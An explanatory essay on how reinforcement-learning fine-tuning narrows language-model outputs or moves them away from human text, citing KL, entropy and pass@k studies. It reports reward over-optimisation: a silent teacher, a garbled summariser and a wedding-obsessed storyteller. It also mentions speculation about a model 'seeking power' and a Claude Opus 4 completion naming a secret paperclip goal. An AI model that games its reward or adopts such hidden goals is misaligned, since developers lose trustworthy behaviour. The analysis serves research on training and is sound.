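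Most of the KL came at the beginning. The base model assigns a low probability to a teacher falling silent, but after a few empty lines it assigns a high probability to more of them, so the policy can continue the pattern while adding almost no KL. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit on total KL, the average KL per token halved. Empty lines still made up about the same share of the teacher's lines with a limit of 10 nats, and a larger share with 20. They advise developers to watch the total KL over a conversation, because behaviour can change permanently even when the average per token is low.

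They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Which teacher it more often judged better | Which it more often judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

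The teacher with more freedom to pursue reward was worse and simpler, at least according to an automatic judge. No people rated the transcripts.

### How often do teachers say nothing?

The experiment shows that the silent teacher narrowed. Cohen and colleagues use the size of the KL budget to argue that it also left the human distribution. If a policy always does something that has probability q under a reference distribution, its KL divergence from that reference is at least log(1/q) nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a policy that is always silent is more than 10 nats from the human distribution if human teachers stay silent in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations.

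They think fewer than one in 22,000 human teachers would keep saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the policy is probably more than 10 nats from people, although it is at most 10 from the base model. This would be a practical example of the triangle inequality failing. But the human rate is their guess, and they didn't count silent teachers in any collection of conversations.

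The calculation also assumes that the policy is silent nearly every time, but the 10-nat teacher was only moderately successful. If a policy were silent in half its conversations, the silence alone would put it more than 10 nats from people only if people were silent in fewer than about one in two billion.

How far the policy has departed from human behaviour also depends on the reference. A base model predicts documents, and some documents may contain a column of "Teacher:" and "Student:" labels with nothing after them, such as a worksheet for pupils to fill in. Such text could be more common than one in 22,000 even if no teacher ever behaved that way. The policy would then be further from what teachers do in conversation than from what people write.

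Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly confirm their theory. Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, though they argue that a problem in such a careful and open-minded predictor should make developers wary of systems that come closer to it. The base model and the fine-tuning were both too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes. The experiment also does not test the premise that high-reward policies are simple. Silence probably earns the most reward available, but it would be simple under any reward function, and this one happened to favour it.

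The experiment does support the idea that an optimiser can, with little penalty, turn a simple behaviour that the base model rarely produces into the usual one. Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure.

### "Pls halp"

Training a model against a reward model based on human ratings can also lead to text that nobody would write. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. They also published samples from a model optimised too far against that reward model.

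In one post, someone whose fridge had been broken for a month complained about the landlord. The model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Other posts were about a roommate's rent, old scars and a wish to learn gymnastics, but their summaries followed almost the same template. All eight samples include the phrase "negatively effecting", an insult, a plea containing "pls" and some version of the invented word "thoghtwise".

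Posts on different subjects received nearly the same summary, so by the measures that Kirk and colleagues used, this model had lost much of its diversity across prompts. The wording was also unhuman. People often confuse "effecting" with "affecting", and "pls halp" is ordinary internet slang, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing "thoghtwise" in a summary of every post. The model's plan was still ordinary, though. The researchers who trained the model note that the summaries "do still reflect the rough gist of the post", so it was still doing what they had asked.

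The researchers give the KL divergence for their more ordinary models but not for this one. Three models trained against the same reward model, with penalty strengths of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from their starting model. One of the two final models was 18.0 nats away, well over the silent teacher's smaller budget. Its published samples were still plain summaries that a person could have written, so a larger distance from the starting model did not mean stranger text.

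### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when it happened. Janus retells it from memory as "something like this", so the details are uncertain. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model for positive sentiment, and whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the story moved there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

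The researchers apparently used prompts only from a collection of fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. If the account is accurate, the model had clearly narrowed, but it is less clear that it had left the human distribution. Many novels end with a wedding, so a reader of one of these stories might notice nothing wrong. It is stranger to abandon a story halfway through and start another with a wedding in it, but one reported case is weak evidence of how often the model did this.

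Janus suggests that the model may have used the section break to escape the constraints of the earlier text and keep more options open, which would make it an early example of a model seeking power. Janus also predicts that such breaks would be more common when the story in the prompt cannot quickly lead to a wedding. Nobody has reported testing this on the original model. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded positive words, section breaks are common in fiction, and some stories that continued after a break happened to earn more reward.

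The teacher and the storyteller both earned reward for positive sentiment, but only the storyteller was rewarded for its own text, so it could earn more by writing about happy occasions. The teacher's reward depended on someone else's replies, which it could influence but not write, and it ended up eliciting many neutral ones.

### Text too predictable to be human

Text can be unhuman because it contains a very unlikely word, such as the invented "thoghtwise", or because every word in it is too likely. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the openings of web pages and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They measured the continuations' perplexity under GPT-2 itself and counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

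| Source of the text | Perplexity | Surprisal per token (nats) | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 2.57 | 0.36% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Most likely token every time | 1.50 | 0.41 | 73.66% |

Plain sampling, which draws tokens according to the model's probabilities, made the text less predictable than human writing because tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each had a small probability but together had too much. At each step, nucleus sampling removes most of them by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. Beam search and always choosing the most likely token narrow the output much further.

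A little narrowing therefore brought GPT-2's output closer to human text, but too much moved it further away. Nucleus sampling raised its score on Hashimoto and colleagues' combined measure of quality and diversity from 0.67 to 0.97. Sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7 instead lowered the score to 0.08. None of these methods used a reward or further training, so the unhuman text came entirely from sampling more often the tokens that already had high probability.

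With beam search, GPT-2's news story about English-speaking unicorns turned into the name of a Mexican university, repeated over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more likely, for almost every phrase they tried. This resembles the silent teacher's conversations, where a few empty lines were enough to make the base model predict more. When they widened the beam to 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 gave the highest score to stopping immediately, much as the translation model gave the highest score to an empty translation.

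Models also tend to repeat when they only have to predict the next token of human-written text. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 62% of a model's predictions were tokens that had already appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 49% of the tokens that people actually used.

### Why people are not more predictable

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people regularly choose less predictable but more informative words because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, they avoid stating the obvious. If this is right, training a larger model in the same way would not remove the gap between its most likely text and human text.

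Probability alone explains part of the gap, without any appeal to psychology. Even if people chose each word at random from h, they would almost never produce the most likely long text, just as the biased coin described earlier almost never lands heads 100 times in a row.

In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim that the surprisal of each word in natural text tends to be close to the entropy of the choice at that point. When many words would fit, people tend to pick a fairly surprising one, and when only one would fit, they use it. The researchers tested this on human text from three kinds of task, using a language model to calculate each word's surprisal and the entropy at that point. The differences between the two clustered around zero. In *On the Typicality of Musical Sequences*, Bjare and Lattner (2022) report the same pattern for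 the notes of human melodies.

The differences centre on zero, but this is weak evidence about people. Entropy is the average surprisal of what a distribution produces, so the average difference would be close to zero for any text that the model predicts well. The narrow spread around zero is more informative, because the differences could vary much more and still have the same average.

Meister and colleagues turned the idea into a method for choosing words. At each step, a program selects words in order of how close their surprisal is to the entropy, stopping when their combined probability reaches a chosen total. It then samples from those words. Suppose one word has a probability of 40% and 60 others have 1% each. The entropy is 3.13 nats, while the surprisal is 0.92 nats for the most likely word and 4.61 nats for each of the others. The rarer words are closer to the entropy, so if the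 chosen total is 20%, the program keeps 20 of them and drops the most likely word.

When a larger version of GPT-2 wrote stories, people rated typical sampling about the same as the alternatives. Human stories scored 4.12 on average, and every sampling method scored between 4.09 and 4.15, with standard errors of about 0.02. The strictest version of typical sampling, with a total of 20%, had the highest average rating. But it also had the lowest score on MAUVE, which measures how closely a whole collection of text resembles human text. It scored 0.78, while all the other methods scored at least 0.88.

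## Does reinforcement learning sharpen old behaviour or build new strategies?

Reinforcement learning has produced failures such as silent teachers and misspelled summaries, but it also produces models that solve many more problems than they did before. Researchers disagree about how. Training may make a model more reliable at what it could already do, which is a kind of narrowing. Or it may build strategies that the starting model almost never used, and the model might then do things that people don't do either.

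### Solving a problem at least once

Most of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy. For a larger k, researchers draw n attempts at each problem, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k of those attempts, chosen at random, would include at least one correct one:

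pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 attempts at a problem are correct, its pass@128 is about 75%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a starting model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of them 80% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 48%, but it can't exceed 60% with any number of attempts. The starting model exceeds 60% after 18 attempts and solves practically every problem within 256. On a graph of pass@k against k, the trained model's curve starts higher, but the starting model's curve later rises above it.

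Many researchers read such a crossing as a sign of sharpening, because the starting model could already solve every problem the trained model does well on. But sharpening in the strict sense keeps a model's outputs in the same order of probability. The starting model in this example was wrong 95% of the time. If it usually gave the same wrong answer, training has changed the order by making the right answer more likely than that one. "Selection" is a better word for this, because it requires a reward or some other signal of which answers are right, whereas sharpening doesn't.

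### Gains and losses

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by RLVR with their starting models and found curves of this kind in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at each problem.

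The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and tested it during training on 821 competition problems that were not in its training data.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly moved. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The results were less uniform in a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms. On the same problems, pass@256 ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three algorithms finished slightly above the base model. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, all six did. These figures are more consistent with training that adds almost no newly solvable problems than with training that always makes the model lose some it could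 already solve.

Average scores don't show which problems a model solves, so Yue and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that its starting model had solved.

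Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven of these. At least one attempt reasoned correctly on five, and one case was ambiguous. The trained model had solved six, four of them with correct reasoning. These samples are small, but programming problems showed the same pattern, and a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing.

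Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model could already produce all the trained model's reasoning. They measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model and found that it matched that of the more predictable of the base model's own solutions, but they used only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens, so it can miss a few unlikely ones. Five tokens to which the base model gives a probability of one in 1,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 3.5%, yet those tokens might be the ones that solve the problem.

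Wu and colleagues sorted problems by whether only the starting model, only the trained model, both or neither solved them. They allowed up to 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the test. One of the main methods they studied was ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for an unusually long time.

| Trained model | Both | Only trained model | Only starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
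| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The trained models lost more problems than they gained in every comparison. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a run of that length, so nearly half the time, one of two runs of the same model would solve the problem and the other would not. However, chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 23 losses and 16 gains, but not 175 losses and 48 gains.

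Success rates still changed a great deal on many of the problems that both models solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, one version of ProRL was right in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL 30%.

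Training can also make a model's choice of each token more varied while making its final answers less varied, so token entropy alone can be misleading. In ProRL, token entropy did not collapse, and its average rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats. But the entropy of the final answers, over 32 attempts per problem, fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats, which means the effective number of different answers dropped from 3.7 to 1.9. Part of this drop came from accuracy rising from 54.5% to 65.4%, since correct attempts at a problem all give the same answer.

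Low entropy also can't fully explain the lost problems. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. They suggest that the difficulty is exploration. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves can improve without an obvious limit, but a language model has far more possible texts to choose from than a Go program has positions, so it relies on its pretraining to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from what pretraining made likely are mostly nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes them even rarer.

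Imitation works differently because the examples can come from outside the model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. When Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on one dataset, it gained 28 Minerva problems and lost 18 with supervised fine-tuning, while it gained 12 and lost 34 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still gave higher single-attempt accuracy, at 40.8% compared with 36.0%.

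### Getting the same result without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens p, sharpening p directly should work just as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tries this, with a target called the "power distribution", formed by raising the probability of each complete text to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to one. The method uses no reward and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

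Sharpening the distribution over whole texts is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model begins a solution with word A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with word B and then chooses equally among three continuations, so each complete text that starts with B has a probability of 20%. A temperature of one half squares the probabilities of the first words and rescales them to sum to one, so the model picks B 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead gives 0.16 for the text that starts with A and 0.04 for each of the three that start with B, or 0.12 in total. After rescaling, the model picks A 57% of the time, which makes A the more likely first word.

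No program can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du use a method that needs only ratios. The program writes a stretch of text, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. If the new version is more likely under the base model, the program keeps it. Otherwise it keeps it with a probability of

(p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1),

provided that the base model itself did the rewriting. With an α of 4, a version half as likely as the old one survives one time in eight. After many rounds, the program adds another stretch of text and repeats.

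Karan and Du report that their method nearly matched GRPO, DeepSeek's group-scoring method, on MATH500 and sometimes beat it on programming and other tasks that the GRPO model had not been trained on. Their method also solved more problems than GRPO when allowed several attempts. If these results held generally, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning would come from sharpening in the strict sense.

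Zhang, Lu and colleagues later found a much smaller benefit in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), which applied the method to Qwen3-4B-Base with an α of 4 and at most 8,192 tokens per solution. On MATH500, the method raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the method scored 9.6% and 13.8%, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token, and about 23% in both years for the RL-trained model. Each year has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the gap to the RL-trained model is large.

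Power sampling also raised the share of AIME solutions that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Holtzman and colleagues found repetitive text near the peaks of GPT-2's distribution, so one would expect this increase.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how many of the trained model's tokens the base model would need to reach similar accuracy. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If these differed, they used the trained model's token; otherwise, they sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Each of these tokens also changed what the base model wrote next, and the solutions became nearly twice as long.

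One of these borrowed tokens was always the first word, "Alright". Making the base model begin with "Alright" and generate the rest itself raised accuracy to 13.2%, a rise equal to about a third of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so it probably helps by prompting a more careful style of writing that the base model can already produce. This part of the gain looks like selection among existing behaviours. The later tokens added another 5.2 points, which simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce.

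The borrowed tokens also preserved more variety than full training. Within 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. This suggests that a model can gain most of the accuracy of full training without losing the ability to solve as many problems. The combined system does use more computing power, because it runs both models at every step.

Two models can disagree about the next token even if training only sharpened the distribution, as the example of words A and B shows. Power sampling is also only approximate, and might have failed because it did not reach the true power distribution. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) addressed this by training models to sharpen themselves. It used the same reinforcement learning procedure throughout and changed only the objective. In one setting, the reward was 1 for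 a correct answer. In another, it was the log-probability that the starting model gave to the text, which rewards a model for writing the text most likely under the starting model.

With sharpening, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, peaked at 63.5% on MATH500 and then collapsed to 19.6%. When trained on correct answers instead, it reached 66.9% and stayed there. Mittal and colleagues traced the collapse to length. Sharpening rewards probable text, and every extra token lowers a text's probability, so the model earned more reward by writing less. When the researchers left the end-of-text marker out of the calculation and fixed the length, the final score rose to 60.0%.

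On harder competition problems, with a stronger model, the sharpening methods that need no training did worse than ordinary sampling, and training on correct answers did best. Sharpening can therefore account for much of the gain on problems that a model already nearly solves, because its most likely answer tends to be right. On hard problems the most likely answer tends to be wrong, and the model needs the reward to correct it. But a reward could help just by selecting solutions that the starting model occasionally finds, so these experiments don't show that training builds new ones.

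### Shortcuts that pretraining never contained

It is hard to show that a strategy is new to an ordinary language model, because nobody can search all its training data for earlier examples. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by creating all the training data themselves. They invented an alphabet of 20 symbols and a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a short string. Applying a rule backwards, which they call a contraction, turns the string back into the symbol. They pretrained a small network on long chains of random steps, each applying one rule forwards or backwards.

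They then gave the network long strings and rewarded it for reducing each one to the right single symbol in at most 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so a solution could earn it even if some steps broke the rules. At the first of five difficulty levels, the model could finish within the limit by applying one rule at a time. Each higher level needed one more step than the level below and so went further over the limit, which meant the model could solve those problems only by combining steps.

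With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved 10 of 16 test problems at the first level, three at the second and one at the third. It solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in about 33,000 attempts, which puts its average success rate there below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning that included no problems from those two levels, the network could solve problems there within 16 attempts.

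Since the researchers knew every rule, a program could check every step. Suppose the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a". Then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". The trained network learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one step, a valid step that never appeared in pretraining. These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500. The network also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once, and it reused many of its shortcuts on later problems.

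Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with a method that keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them. That method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. The difference comes from the scoring rule. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and nine of the failures. Imitation copies the shortcut from the two successes. GRPO scores each success at +1.73 and each failure at −0.58, so the 11 attempts with the shortcut total −1.73 and the shortcut becomes less likely.

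The valid shortcuts still depended on pretraining. In some runs, the researchers made contractions less likely to follow one another in the pretraining chains. The shortcuts then did not reliably appear, even when contractions were as common overall as in other runs. The network had to be able to reduce a string over several steps before it could learn to compress those steps into one.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the starting model almost never uses. But the hard problems were hard because of the token limit. They used the same rules as the easy ones, and a pretrained network with a higher limit might have solved some of them step by step.

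In a second experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens so that the model could not just recall what it knew about them. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to remove one operation at a time, then applied reinforcement learning. The test problems were too long to solve one operation at a time and came in four levels of 40 problems each. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels. The supervised model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut.

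The trained model also simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to "X" in seven of the nine circuits where this was possible, although neither stage of training had demonstrated or required that step. Exclusive-or is true only when its two inputs differ, so "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false and can be dropped. This simplification is better evidence of a general method than a memorised string would be. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included similar simplifications, and the supervised stage had trained the model to take small steps. Reinforcement learning may have reconnected the new tokens with knowledge from pretraining, in which case the shortcut was new to the supervised model but not to the original one.

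### Longer training and a little help

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that with long enough reinforcement learning, a model can solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling. According to Wu and colleagues, the recipe tries to prevent entropy collapse with a KL penalty, occasional resets of the penalty's reference model, and changes to GRPO. Liu and three *ProRL* co-authors also worked with Wu on the study that counted 175 losses against 48 gains. That study confirms a weaker form of the original claim. An earlier version of ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts on three sets of puzzles, but these tasks were exceptions.

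Long training doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Even a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has only a 6% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of the model's ability. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten just out of reach, obtained worked solutions from a teacher, and trained the model to imitate them. They then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and went through the whole cycle three times.

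Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Twenty examples a round is very little teaching, so reinforcement learning was probably largely responsible for spreading the new methods to other problems. But the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. The model also practised on different problems than it did under ordinary RLVR.

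### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much room the tests leave for improvement. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of MATH500 in 256 attempts, so training could add at most 4%. At the two hardest levels of the invented grammar, the starting model solved none of the problems, so any success after training was a gain. Wu and colleagues found that problems only the trained model solved made up 0.7% of ProRL-1.5B-v2's successes in mathematics and 3.6% outside it. For OLMo-2, a weaker starting model that they tested with fewer attempts, the share was 10%.

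Whether a problem counts as new also depends on how many attempts the starting model gets. If it solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, it has a 12% chance of solving it in 256 attempts and a 98% chance in 8,192. When the trained model solves that problem, it will usually count as new in a study that allows 256 attempts but not in one that allows 8,192. Some of the gains that Cai and colleagues measured at 256 attempts might therefore disappear at 8,192. More attempts also make lucky guesses more common, so no number is right for every purpose. Length limits have a similar effect. The grammar problems were out of reach only because the researchers stopped each solution at 256 tokens.

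Training length is a weaker explanation. The shortcuts in the grammar took thousands of rounds to spread, while Yue and colleagues stopped after 450 steps, which might have been too early to see anything similar. But a round in one experiment isn't equivalent to a step in the other, and when researchers trained language models for longer, they usually saw more losses. On one set of olympiad problems, Wu and colleagues found that a model had gained 13 and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained five and lost 61 after 300. Longer training can help only if the model keeps finding new solutions to reinforce, and ordinary training tends to make them rarer.

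The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. In competition mathematics, a base model has read so many solutions that it can already produce most of the answers that would earn a reward, and training mainly selects among these. When the model knows the separate steps but has rarely seen them combined, training can build the combination gradually, as in the earlier example of a three-step plan learned one step at a time. Abdulsalam and colleagues found both processes in the same network, which first became more reliable at single steps and only later learned to combine them.

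### New to the model, or new to people?

All these studies compare the fine-tuned policy π with its starting model, not with the human distribution h. In several cases the starting model was not a base model. ProRL, for example, began with a small model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so "new" in that study means new relative to a model trained to imitate another language model.

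A strategy can be new to the starting model but ordinary among people. Anyone who has taken a course in logic would replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with "X", and people skip steps in the same way whenever they do algebra. If people use a method 1% of the time, the starting model uses it once in a million attempts, and the trained model uses it half the time, pass@k will show a new ability. But the model has become more like people in that it now uses a human method it had almost never used.

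Even the most thorough evidence that training creates nothing new would not show that a model has stayed within the human distribution. Suppose an action that people almost never take would solve a problem, and the base model takes it once in 100 attempts. The base model would almost certainly take it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a trained model that always took it would count as preserving an old success, although hardly any person would do the same.

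Benchmarks make it especially hard to detect whether a model has left the human distribution, because people wrote the problems and have solved most of them. The solutions are therefore within human reach, and only the reasoning that leads to them could be unlike a person's. When Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they checked whether it was correct, not whether a person would have reasoned that way. Borrowing a trained model's tokens shows where it differs from its base model, but not which model's token a mathematician would prefer.

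Open mathematical problems remove one of these difficulties, since nobody has published a solution for a model to copy, but they still don't show what people would produce if they tried. If 20 mathematicians work seriously on a problem and each has a 5% chance of finding a proof, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. The problem may therefore stay open even though one in 20 of the people who try would solve it. Many open problems have received much less attention than that. The problems that a model has solved are also likely to be ones that were easier than their reputation.

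A model's solution to an open problem is stronger evidence if many experts have worked on the problem for a long time, as with the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem in Go. Even then, the proof might combine familiar techniques in a new way, or it might depend on a step that specialists still find strange after checking it. A proof checker would accept both, so a mathematician has to read the proof and judge whether people in the field would have tried it. We also can't tell from the solution alone whether reinforcement learning built the strategy, because a base model might have produced the same proof once in a very large number of attempts.

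## Why the two are confused, and how to tell them apart

Asking specialists whether anyone would have tried a proof is slow, so developers usually watch a few numbers during training instead. Developers can't use some of these numbers to tell narrowing from leaving the human distribution, and some of the words they use for the numbers cover both.

### The same number and the same word

KL divergence combines low entropy and high surprisal, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. In the example of the employee with the late report, suppose a half-trained policy sets off the fire alarm 8.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as people do. Its KL from people is 0.69 nats. If further training makes the policy always work through the night, its KL is still 0.69 nats, although it has gone from unhuman to narrow.

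*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a related problem in real training. When a policy collapses, its reward improves, its KL levels off and each output scores well. The collapse shows up only in measures of many outputs together, such as their diversity or whether the model still does well on reworded prompts. Most RLHF training doesn't include such measures.

The phrase "distribution shift" causes similar confusion. It usually means that a system receives inputs unlike its training data, as when a hospital uses a program trained on another hospital's scans. But people could also use it for any change in a model's outputs after fine-tuning, whether the model has started repeating itself or doing something bizarre.

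One of Janus's examples shows that one meaning can apply without the other. The prompt was a 4chan-style story about a lawyer hired by an AI system. Janus called it "out of distribution" because the fine-tuning data probably contained nothing like it. The model's continuations were narrow, with the narrator repeatedly walking out, but a person could easily have written any of them. It is clearer to say what changed and what it is being compared with, for example that a model's stories are less varied than its base model's.

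### One run, both effects

Reinforcement learning can cause both narrowing and departure from the human distribution in the same run, because it makes the behaviour that earned the most reward more common, whether or not people behave that way. OpenAI's over-optimised summariser settled on a single template, which is narrowing, and used an invented word, which is departure.

A fall in entropy during training doesn't show whether a model is narrowing within the human distribution or leaving it. *What Broke & Why* reports on an agent that learned to use a search tool. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and it stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traces such collapses mainly to tokens from attempts that scored above average. An agent could have an entropy of 0.070 whether it always ran the same sensible search or the same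 absurd one.

### When the base model stands in for people

Developers often compare a fine-tuned model with its base model because they have no data on what people would do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives an example that shows the risk of this comparison. When someone began the reasoning of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its "secret goal of", the model completed the sentence with making paperclips.

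Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that fine-tuning rewarded this goal, and think the model drew on those stories. A base model trained on them would probably give the continuation a fairly high probability, and so would a person asked to finish the sentence. The line is ordinary in fiction, but it would be very strange for someone answering customers' questions to actually have this aim, and a low surprisal under the base model would not reveal that.

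A fine-tuned model can also appear to have left the human distribution when it has not. Coding agents issue commands in rigid formats that people seldom type by hand, so a base model may give a low probability to an action that any programmer would take.

### Does a fixed answer show a purpose?

A model that very confidently gives one answer can seem to be pursuing a goal. Janus wrote that text-davinci-002's behaviour resembled that of "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but did not claim to know what this meant. Janus used "simulator" to mean a system like the base model davinci, whose continuations differ widely because each fills in different facts that the prompt left open.

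Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, make a more careful argument of this kind. They measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions on different texts. For the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. Chat replies might be easier to predict, so they also gave five fine-tuned models one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

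Fine-tuned models also selected a subject before generating the first word. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For all eight, the fine-tuned model's answers covered fewer subjects than the base model's. The researchers then forced answers to begin with a subject they had picked, such as haggis. The fine-tuned model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the request itself was about haggis, while the base model's was lower.

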